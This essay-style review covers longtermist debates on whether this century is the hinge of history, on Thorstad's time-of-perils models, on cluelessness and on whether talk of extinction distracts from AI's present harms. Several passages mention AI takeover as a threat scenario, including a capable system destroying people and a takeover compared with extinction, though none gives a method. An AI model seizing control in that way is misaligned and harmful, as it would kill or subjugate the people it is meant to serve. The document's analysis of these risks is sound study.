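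Ord proposed a prior that falls over time, because an early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one. He used a version of Laplace's rule, under which something that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord thinks it is better to count lives than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% under a variant of the rule that he prefers.

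MacAskill objected that the same rule would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew billions would follow. Ord said he would not use the rule for strength, since one person being strong does not prevent another from being stronger. This is a fair defence, but the rule gives a prior for a decisive event happening, while MacAskill wants to know whether anyone alive can affect it. The rule's result also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first farms or the first computers.

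These rules for setting a prior all look reasonable at first sight, but their results range from 5% to one in a million trillion. Someone who dismisses urgency because the prior is low is therefore relying mostly on their choice of rule.

### How unusual this century is

Karnofsky had a similar doubt about his own view, and in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) he called it his biggest source of past hesitation. He thought this century had a 15–30% chance of being the most important, by one definition or another. But humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a given century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

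Karnofsky then argues that the decisive century is likely to come early. People went from the first civilisations to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years, so if they ever launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy, it will probably not take them millions of years. Suppose they do it within 100,000 years, or have a 10% chance of doing it within 10,000. Either way, each century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. This is far above 1 in 10 million, but Karnofsky admits that it is still about 100 times too low to support his conclusion.

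Rapid economic growth is further evidence that the present is unusually influential, and MacAskill considers it the strongest argument. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and Karnofsky thinks it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 8,000 years. MacAskill calculates that after 10,000 years of just 2% annual growth, the economy would be producing 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So the period of rapid growth must be brief, and because people are inventing things so quickly, it is also when they are most likely to come across an invention that determines the future.

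He gives some weight to the fact that everyone still lives on one planet. Civilisation is small compared with what it may become, so a given sum of money is a larger share of the total than it might be later, and one person can reach almost everybody else at once. But people may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, so both arguments do little to distinguish this century from the next few.

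Karnofsky needs evidence about AI to close the rest of the gap. He begins with a report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run. The report forecast AGI almost entirely from how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had made and their lack of success so far. Its best estimate was an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Since researchers began only in the 1950s, a few decades of failure is weak evidence about whether the task takes decades or millennia.

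Using more detailed evidence, he estimated a chance of about two-thirds that AI would be able to automate scientific research by 2100. If so, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the three estimates gives at least a one-in-six chance that all three hold.

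Karnofsky's last step matters a great deal for the comparison with other centuries, because AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and several later inventions might do the same. This century would then be one of several important ones. AI progress in 2026 has strengthened his first step much more than his last. Even if AI were certain to automate research by 2100, his figures would imply only about a one in four chance that this century is the most important.

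### Whether influence grows with knowledge

In his other argument, which does not need a prior, MacAskill asks what a well-educated European in 1600 should have done with money meant for the far future. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that mice arose spontaneously from straw. People of that time also regarded slavery as natural and celebrated the torture of heretics. They did not know about the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about it if they had. MacAskill thinks it is fairly clear that this person should have passed the money on to people living now.

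MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less obviously, of someone in 1920 or 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of creating future people became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If influence has grown because knowledge has, and knowledge keeps growing, later people should be more influential still. They may know how large a disaster civilisation could survive, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous good. He does not conclude that people should save for ever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

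Mogensen finds it surprising that influence would grow over time, because earlier events cause later ones. People in 1600 affected everyone born since. They count as less influential only because MacAskill's definition excludes the good they could have done by investing. Mogensen cannot find a clear line between investment and direct expenditure.

MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet he says that people in 1600 may have had a good opportunity to shape the values of their time, for instance through religious institutions, and he counts this as direct work. It is hard to see why persuading people to oppose torture should be direct work if persuading them to be altruists is investment. If investment meant any spending for the sake of distant results, almost all longtermist work would count as investment. The same difficulty arises with AI,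 where a grant to train safety researchers might produce results through an experiment next year or through the students they teach decades from now.

Even a clear upward trend in influence would not by itself be a reason to save. Suppose a unit of money spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and a unit invested at each date did the same. Direct spending would have become a hundred times more effective, but investing would be no better than spending at any date. A donor needs to compare the two options when deciding, and Mogensen points out that MacAskill's history covers only the results of direct spending.

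These objections make the inductive argument a poor guide to when to give, but they don't refute its central observation that later people will probably know much more. If later people will also have the same choices, that is still a good reason to let them decide.

### Whether MacAskill has contradicted himself

By 2025 MacAskill was working mainly on AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he distinguished between an "outside view", which means expecting long-standing trends to continue, and an "inside view", which means examining what is driving events in the particular case. His scepticism about the hinge of history came from the outside view. He had since compared the two informally and thought the inside view had led to better predictions, for example about the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI.

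He also argues that the next five or ten years "really are a special time" because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If it began at 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year, it would equal the whole economy in ten years. Progress that depends on this growth must therefore come soon or slow down.

His 2020 and 2025 conclusions are compatible. In 2020 he accepted that the present might be unusually influential and denied only that people now are likely to be among the most influential ever. In his summary of his 2025 essay for Forethought, he writes that several developments with extremely lasting effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. This does not rule out more influential times later. He is "not very confident" that such events will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering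 them would be very valuable.

His method has changed more. In 2020 he thought informal arguments about AI could not overcome a very low prior, but by 2025 he was using similar arguments to guide his research. New evidence justifies part of the change. He had complained that arguments for the present being the most influential time generally did not use data or extrapolate trends. By 2025, researchers had measured rapid growth in computing power and were testing how well AI could do machine-learning research. METR's finding that AI is now speeding up its own development also favours the inside view.

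The track record is weaker evidence. MacAskill says he wishes he had kept it more formally, and people remember successful forecasts more easily than failed ones. He also says that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, do not share many of his present views. None of the evidence here comes close to a Bayes factor of 10 million, so someone who still accepts his original prior should doubt that this is the most influential time of all.

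### Being urgent without being the most influential

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, assessed six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, and added one of their own. They wanted a definition that focuses on human agency, is relevant to decisions and has implications for how people use resources, but none fully met all three criteria. They conclude that strong action on present risks does not require the present to be the most critical moment in history, and they recommend studying specific risks and decisions instead.

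MacAskill considered a similar reply in his paper and thought it failed. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account, the arrival of superintelligence decides everything that comes after it, so anyone who doubts that this is the most influential time has to reject it. Rejecting the account is a problem for people who are confident of it, but someone who gives it a 10% chance can still think a later time is probably more influential.

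He also argues that if a later time matters even more, people should save their resources for it. They can save money, and to some extent knowledge and institutions, but not the chance to decide whether to build a dangerous system. If such a system kills everyone, nobody will be left to use the savings.

Even for money, the comparison depends on whether the savings will survive and still be useful. MacAskill excludes the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in from influentialness because the economic model he uses includes it separately, as a discount on the future. This discount can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If there is a 1% chance each year that something makes the fund useless, its expected growth over 200 years falls from about 17,000-fold to about 2,300-fold. If the chance is 5% each year, the fund's expected value shrinks.

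Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that AI will settle humanity's future within ten years, after which money can no longer help. If they invest $100 at 5%, they will have about $163 in ten years, but there is a 50% chance that it will come too late, so its expected useful value is about $81. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if each dollar would do at least about 23% more good later than now. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the present compares with the rest of history.

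A high chance that AGI comes soon does not by itself show that the present is the most influential time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each arrival date is and how much good a strategy would do if AGI arrived then. For example, if AGI has a 60% chance of arriving soon and a 40% chance of arriving later, but a grant would do three times as much good in the later case, most of the grant's expected value comes from the later case. A donor might then prefer work that takes years to produce results, such as training researchers, and still have reason to start it now.

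Some actions are worthwhile whether or not the present is the most influential time. The philosopher Peter Singer, quoted by the Prindle Institute (2022), argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything to improve the future if this is the hinge of history, and is good even if it is not. A long pause in AI development does not have this separate benefit, so the case for it depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

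## How much good acting now can do, and whether it can be foreseen

The value of a pause, or any other measure that might prevent an AI catastrophe, depends on how much it reduces the risk and how much future it would save. If other dangers are likely to kill everyone soon afterwards, preventing one catastrophe gains little time. Greater overall danger can therefore make preventing an AI catastrophe less valuable.

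### How high risk can lower the value of reducing it

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked this out with what he calls the Simple Model, which builds on work by Ord. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, that the risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, r, and that a catastrophe means extinction. A century counts only if people survive it. The expected value of the future is then

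v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Those who survive have had this century, worth v, and have the same kind of future ahead of them as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is

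fr × v/r = fv

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A cut from 20% to 18% adds two percentage points to the chance of getting 5v. A cut from 2% to 1.8% adds only 0.2 percentage points, but to the chance of getting 50v.

The result is worse for pessimists if a given effort lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Reducing a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v, while reducing a 0.2% risk by the same amount is worth 0.5v, a hundred times as much.

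In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century. Thorstad considers an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth of its size. With about eight billion people alive, a century contains roughly 800 billion years of life, so the action would gain less than one year of life on average. Lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

But by the same arithmetic, a larger reduction in risk, from 20% to 18%, would gain about 80 billion years of life. For people alive today, it would be like saving 160 million of them. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad accepts that some ways of reducing existential risk may be worth their cost for the present generation alone. He disputes the claim that they are astronomically valuable, so that even a minute reduction in risk outweighs almost any other good.

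Future centuries could be worth more than this one, with more people living better lives. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the value of a century stays the same or grows at different rates.

| Value of the Nth century | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

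Growth makes prevention more valuable in every column, but far more so for optimists than for pessimists. The last row roughly describes a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad thinks this assumption is too generous, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink and partly because the expansion would have to begin soon. Exponential growth would overturn his result. At a 20% risk, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, which takes growth of only about 0.2% a year. He replies that such growth can't continue forever. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

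People today might also make every later century safer, for instance by founding institutions that last. The gain is modest while the risk stays high. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, in every century from now on adds five-ninths of v to the value of the future. Cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2%, raises that value from 4v to 49v, but this would take institutions that worked for thousands of years.

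### A short danger followed by safety

The picture changes if the danger passes. In Thorstad's time of perils model, the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls to a much lower level, s, for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is at most v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future.

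Suppose existential risk is 20% a century during the perils and 0.01% a century afterwards, and people cut this century's risk to 18%. Let v be the value of one century. If the perils last only this century, surviving it is worth 10,000v, made up of v for this century and 9,999v for the safe future that follows. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is therefore worth 200v.

If the perils last twenty centuries, the survivors of this one must get through nineteen more. Their chance of doing so is 0.8 to the nineteenth power, or about 1.4%. The safe future is then worth only about 144v to them, and the dangerous centuries add about 5v. Cutting this century's risk by two percentage points is therefore worth about 3v. The same action, with the same effect on today's risk, does nearly seventy times less good.

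| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the 20% chance applied to every day of the year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

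For any given level of later safety, the value of prevention now depends largely on how long the danger lasts. Even if the danger lasts a long time, prevention can still be worth a lot if the future afterwards is very safe. If the later risk were one in a million per century instead of one in ten thousand, the gain after twenty dangerous centuries would be about 290v. Anyone who expects such safety needs reasons to think both that it is possible and that it will come soon.

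### Why the danger might not end soon

Pessimists usually say the risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. He considers three explanations of why it would fall instead. In the example, it falls 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Ord describes humanity as a young agent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much these virtues could achieve. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would give either government less than seven times as many people to care about. For a country with 5% of the world's people, it would be twenty times as many. Even if unity cut the risk twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, the table's best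 case would be 2v. Some countries have tried to make government more patient by appointing officials to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because each extra purchase adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. Economists have suggested that pollution follows this pattern, rising as a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk eventually falls towards zero if safety spending reduces it fast enough.

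Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available, but he doubts that it applies to the dangers pessimists fear most. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the risks from AI and engineered germs come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord himself opposes developing such a device for that reason. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

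The remaining hope is that settling space would protect humanity. If people lived on several planets, humanity would survive an asteroid that hit one of them, but Ord attributes very little of today's risk to nature. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take over the Earth would be defeated by a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

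### Whether AI could end the danger

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself may end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one body that can manage every risk. He does so because the argument raises too many further questions for a single paper. For anyone whose main worry is AI, though, it is the most important argument. A system more capable than people might destroy them, but if they kept control of it, it could also protect them from everything else. Either outcome might end the danger from AI within decades.

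Carl Shulman predicts that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because he expects people to be better protected from particular disasters. He expects cheap detection of germs, settlements in space, and enough wealth and technology to make people safe from natural catastrophes. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter, and supply chains made of small local producers could regrow after a disruption.

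Shulman's other two reasons apply more directly to the risks Thorstad emphasises. Well-behaved AI could block threats from badly behaved AI, and advanced technology could make policies stable, including a ban on wars of mass destruction. Shulman adds that the world will probably end up in some stable situation, because it will keep changing until it reaches one.

He does not need to be sure of this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger ends after this century, as in the 200v example, and a 90% chance that a 20% risk continues forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth about 20v on average, because the first case contributes a tenth of 200v and the second adds very little. The average falls below 1v only if the chance that the danger ends after this century is less than about 0.5%. Shulman therefore objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires more than 99% confidence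 that humanity will not reach a safe and stable state.

However, uncertainty about the risk makes prevention worth much more only if it includes the possibility that the same world is dangerous now and safe later. Suppose someone thinks the risk is either 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. If civilisation lasts a thousand years, the lower figure will look much more likely, so their estimate of the risk will fall. But in the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whichever figure is right, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

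Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists 18 premises that people may need to accept in order to rely on AI for this. Companies must be able to build dangerous AI and have reasons to use it, other disasters must not kill everyone first, and well-behaved AI must be able to permanently remove every other existential risk. The future that follows must also be long, large and good, and it might not be good if it contained vast numbers of suffering animals. Rethink Priorities thinks it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, and warns that people who rely on it may be basing their decisions on chances below 1%.

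A long list of premises can make almost any conclusion look improbable. If each of the 18 premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all 18 were true would be 1.8%. At 90% each, it would be 15%. Rethink Priorities says its premises are placeholders, that some may be unnecessary, and that it does not defend particular probabilities for them. Several state only that AI is dangerous now, so someone who already accepts that should count only the others when asking whether safety will follow.

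Those remaining premises are still hard to satisfy. AI might make everyone richer without making them safer, or it might help people invent new weapons faster than it helps them build defences. Lasting safety also requires something that can keep the peace for thousands of centuries, and the same stability makes lock-in possible. Anyone who thinks no institution could preserve a tyrant's values for a million years should be equally doubtful that one could preserve a ban on dangerous technology for that long.

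Shulman's reply seems to refute the claim that high risk makes prevention unimportant, because 0.5% is a very low threshold, but it does not restore the astronomical numbers. The value of prevention now depends almost entirely on a hopeful forecast about what AI will do later, and nobody has much evidence for or against that forecast.

### If another civilisation took humanity's place

Thorstad's models assign no value to the future after human extinction. As MacAskill points out, this overstates the loss if another species or aliens would build a civilisation instead. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the other, there is a 25% chance that neither will. If these replacements would also be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth a quarter of what the models imply, which matches the "e.g. 75% lower" in Forethought's essay.

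The size of the discount depends on the disaster. After a disease that killed only people, other animals could evolve to replace humans, but if something killed all life on Earth, only aliens could do so, and the discount would be about 50%. The discount also depends on how good the replacements would be. If they were half as good as humans, a 75% chance of being replaced would lower the value of preventing extinction by 37.5%. If they were much better, extinction could improve the far future, though it would still kill everyone alive.

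Another species would take a long time to replace humanity. MacAskill is considering the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will stay habitable. In the worked example, a safe humanity lasts about a million years on average, and another species would probably not appear soon enough to make up for losing those years. So the discount applies mainly to the enormous futures that the case for astronomical value relies on, and much less to the 200v.

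An AI takeover differs from extinction by disease because the AI would probably build its own civilisation and might keep everyone else out. If that civilisation were worthless, nothing would replace what humanity had lost, and a takeover would be up to four times as bad for the far future as extinction by disease. An EA Forum discussion of alien colonisation gives a ratio of about three, assuming that aliens would be as good as humans and would otherwise settle about 70% of the space that humans could reach. If the AI's civilisation were as good as ours, a takeover would not make the far future worse, though it would still harm the people the AI killed or ruled.

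### Whether an effect lasts

All these calculations assume that people can tell how their actions will change the risk. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers the worry that effects on the far future are too hard to predict to guide decisions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions were closer to chance when they looked about five years ahead, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that would show how well people predict more than a century ahead.

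He argues that the problem is mainly ignorance, not lack of power. Someone who knew the exact odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the people who run the world, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Real people are physically able to write the same book, but they don't know what to put in it.

Tarsney focuses on actions meant to put the world into a lasting better state. Such an action matters in the long run only if the better state persists and the worse state would have persisted without the action. Preventing an AI takeover in 2030 does little for the far future if another AI takes over in 2035. Founding a good institution does little if someone else would have founded it a few years later.

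He represents both kinds of failure as "nullifying events", after which it no longer matters what people did today. Examples are a later extinction and the arrival of a replacement civilisation. If such events happen at a constant rate, the chance that an effect still matters shrinks exponentially with time. With an average of one event per 10,000 years, that chance is 37% after 10,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000 years.

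To test whether the far future still matters after this discount, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives. For spending on existential risk, he makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked only on reducing it for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by just one percentage point. The $1 million buys a proportionate share of that work and raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

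If people eventually settle other stars, spending on existential risk does more good than the supplements as long as nullifying events happen less than once in about 7,400 years (0.0135% a year). If people stay on Earth, these events must happen less than once in about 83 million years (0.0000012% a year). Tarsney thinks the first condition is plausible and the second extremely demanding. But both thresholds depend heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the Solar System one day held a hundred times as much value as today, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.6% a year, which seems quite achievable.

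Nobody knows the rate, and this uncertainty favours the far future, because the possibility of a very low rate dominates the average. If humanity settles the stars and the rate is one event per million years, spending on existential risk is worth 47 million times as much as the supplements. Someone who gave that case only a one-in-a-million chance, and counted every other case as worth nothing, would still find the spending on existential risk 47 times better. Tarsney concludes that the argument for the far future is robust for people willing to follow expected value in every case. He also sees why others would reject what philosophers call fanaticism, which is letting such tiny probabilities of vast payoffs settle what they do.

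The charge of fanaticism is more serious for AI decisions that have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, such as how a donor spends $1 million. But a government whose laws could lower the risk by two percentage points would have good reason to act even if it ignored everyone born after 2100.

The case for urgency makes the effects of acting now easier to forecast in one respect. If AI will soon produce an irreversible outcome, such as extinction or lock-in, people only have to foresee which outcome their actions make more likely over the next few years and judge which is better, rather than trace the effects through thousands of years of politics. Even this shorter forecast can still be too hard.

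### When nobody knows which way an action pushes

A person who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and so may change which children they conceive that day. One of those children's descendants may be a dictator. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that such effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself. The effects do not cancel out in practice. Even if each is equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number, just as someone who takes random steps left and right tends to drift away from the start.

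She argues that this should not worry anyone making a decision. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The effects therefore cancel out in expected value, though they will not in fact.

She worries instead about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to think that one action would have better long-run effects, other reasons to think that the alternative would, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and this effect might outweigh the benefit to the children. The arguments on the two sides are far from symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that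 they cancel out.

Starting an AI company because one fears AI fits this description well. The founders could argue that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for at least one leading developer to take the danger seriously. Their company could study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with authority. Critics could answer that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Rethink Priorities lists such race dynamics among the reasons a company might release a dangerous system before checking it properly. The new company would also attract money and talented researchers to the field, and its discoveries would spread to less careful rivals.

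Anthropic's record contains evidence for both sides. It gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations first so they could fix their software. METR estimates that Anthropic has also doubled the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic recently delayed a training run by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project expects this to delay dangerous AI by only a few days. The two sides disagree about what other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed, and none of this evidence shows that.

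Even when the stakes are high, whether founding the company can be expected to do good depends on how rivals are likely to respond. Suppose it would lower this century's risk by two percentage points if rivals copied its safeguards, and raise it by two if they rushed to keep up. Someone who gives copying a 60% chance expects the risk to fall by 0.4 points, while someone who gives it a 40% chance expects the risk to rise by the same amount. If surviving this century is worth 10,000v, as in the example with a short time of perils, the first person values the company at 40v and the second at −40v. A future a thousand times larger would multiply both figures by a thousand, but the two people would still disagree about whether founding the company does more good than harm.

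Perhaps each person should settle on a best guess and act on it. At 55%, the risk falls by 0.2 points and the company is worth founding. Greaves allows that this may be right, but she also explores the view that weak evidence should leave people with a range of probabilities. If a founder's range runs from 40% to 60%, some of those probabilities favour founding the company and others favour not founding it. In that case, the most permissive rule she considers allows both choices, and the strictest allows neither. She thinks a third rule best captures how such decisions feel. Under that rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

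Greaves herself gives the best reason not to be paralysed, which is that ordinary decisions are hard in the same way. A student choosing a degree, a couple deciding whether to have children and a government deciding whether to go to war all have serious reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement and decide, and she regards constant indecision as closer to an illness than to wisdom. If using judgement is the right way to choose a career, it may be the right way to make these larger choices too.

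Cluelessness is also no reason to favor doing nothing. The effects of staying out of the industry are just as disputed, since it would leave the work to people who may care less about the danger. Evidence can reduce the disagreement, because it is mostly about how rivals will behave over a few years. Researchers can check whether other companies adopted a safeguard after one company introduced it, or whether they shortened their testing after a competitor's release.

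These replies justify acting on a considered guess, but not the confidence with which people often discuss the far future. A student who picks the wrong degree can usually switch, while a founder may not learn that the company made things worse until its rivals have sped up. The number of people who may one day live is a reason to look harder for evidence about whether an action helps or harms, but it is no substitute for that evidence. Even the search for evidence can have a disputed effect, since Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

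## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Talk of existential risk from AI could do harm whether or not the risk is real. Since 2023, many people who study or campaign against the harms AI does today have argued that such talk draws attention, money and legislation away from those harms. This Distraction Argument is a causal claim, so it needs evidence of what people and institutions do differently after hearing that AI might kill everyone.

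### Who loses and who gains, according to the critics

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Four researchers who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models replied angrily within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. They wrote that companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale to make products that enriched a few firms. They also wrote that synthetic text and images were spreading prejudice and making it harder to know what to believe, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

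They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants who face automated border controls. They objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" partly because it shifts blame to the machine, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

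Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost the post over a paper that warned about bias in AI, according to Fortune (2023). At a conference in June 2023, she said that the story of AI as an existential threat was a diversion, and that the people telling it were the same ones who put large sums into AI companies. An editorial in *Nature* made a similar case that month, saying that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," as quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the editorial. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argues that doomsday talk encourages investment and a race between nations, weakens calls for regulation, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

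The critics name many specific harms. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, restated the case in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists weigh them. They argue that in an expected-value calculation, even a 1% chance of affecting endless future generations will outweigh any violation of the rights of people alive today. They conclude that work on long-term risks and work on present harms cannot simply coexist, because "one framework is designed to override the other." They think the concerns that lose out include the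 water and energy that data centres use, the conditions of workers who train AI, and chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

In their view, AI companies benefit from worrying about superintelligence because the worry does not threaten their profits. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits will not matter. Safety research also makes the companies look responsible.

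The complaint about expected value is fair against anyone who lets tiny probabilities of vast futures decide everything, but it is much weaker against those like Irving, who fear for people alive today.

### Testing the argument's premises

Swoboda and colleagues put the critics' reasoning into a form that people can check.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
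   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders focus legislation on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this argument unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter prompted the early criticism, but the paper's reasons can be judged on their merits.

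Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this growth better than warnings of doom do, since it would have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. A critic could answer that calling a product powerful enough to end the world is good advertising, but nobody in this exchange has evidence that it swayed investors. Whatever its cause, more investment would not have to reduce work on present harms.

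Executives are prominent in the debate, but so are the academics and others who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues add that powerful industries usually dominate discussion of their own regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down dangers. Some technology executives have made the Distraction Argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Such complaints would be odd if talk of extinction were so useful to AI companies. But companies have different interests, and a firm with a reputation for safety may gain from a debate its rivals would rather avoid.

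There is little evidence on either side about how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and that Google took the feature offline. That shows Google responding to a present harm once it became embarrassing. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. But a company could silence its employees and still prefer to talk in public about the distant future. The claim that long-term risks cost companies nothing has become harder to defend since 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training over safety concerns. They may still find a pause of a few weeks cheaper than paying everyone whose work they used.

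The record in politics is mixed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The UK summit did emphasise existential risk, which makes it the critics' best example. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of local habitats.

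The total amount of attention may not be fixed, contrary to the second premise. A frightening story about AI could make people more curious about everything else AI does. The remedies can also overlap. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, in August 2023, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept, however, that there will be some trade-offs. Someone worried about prejudice might want developers to spend their time removing biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about a takeover might think does little good.

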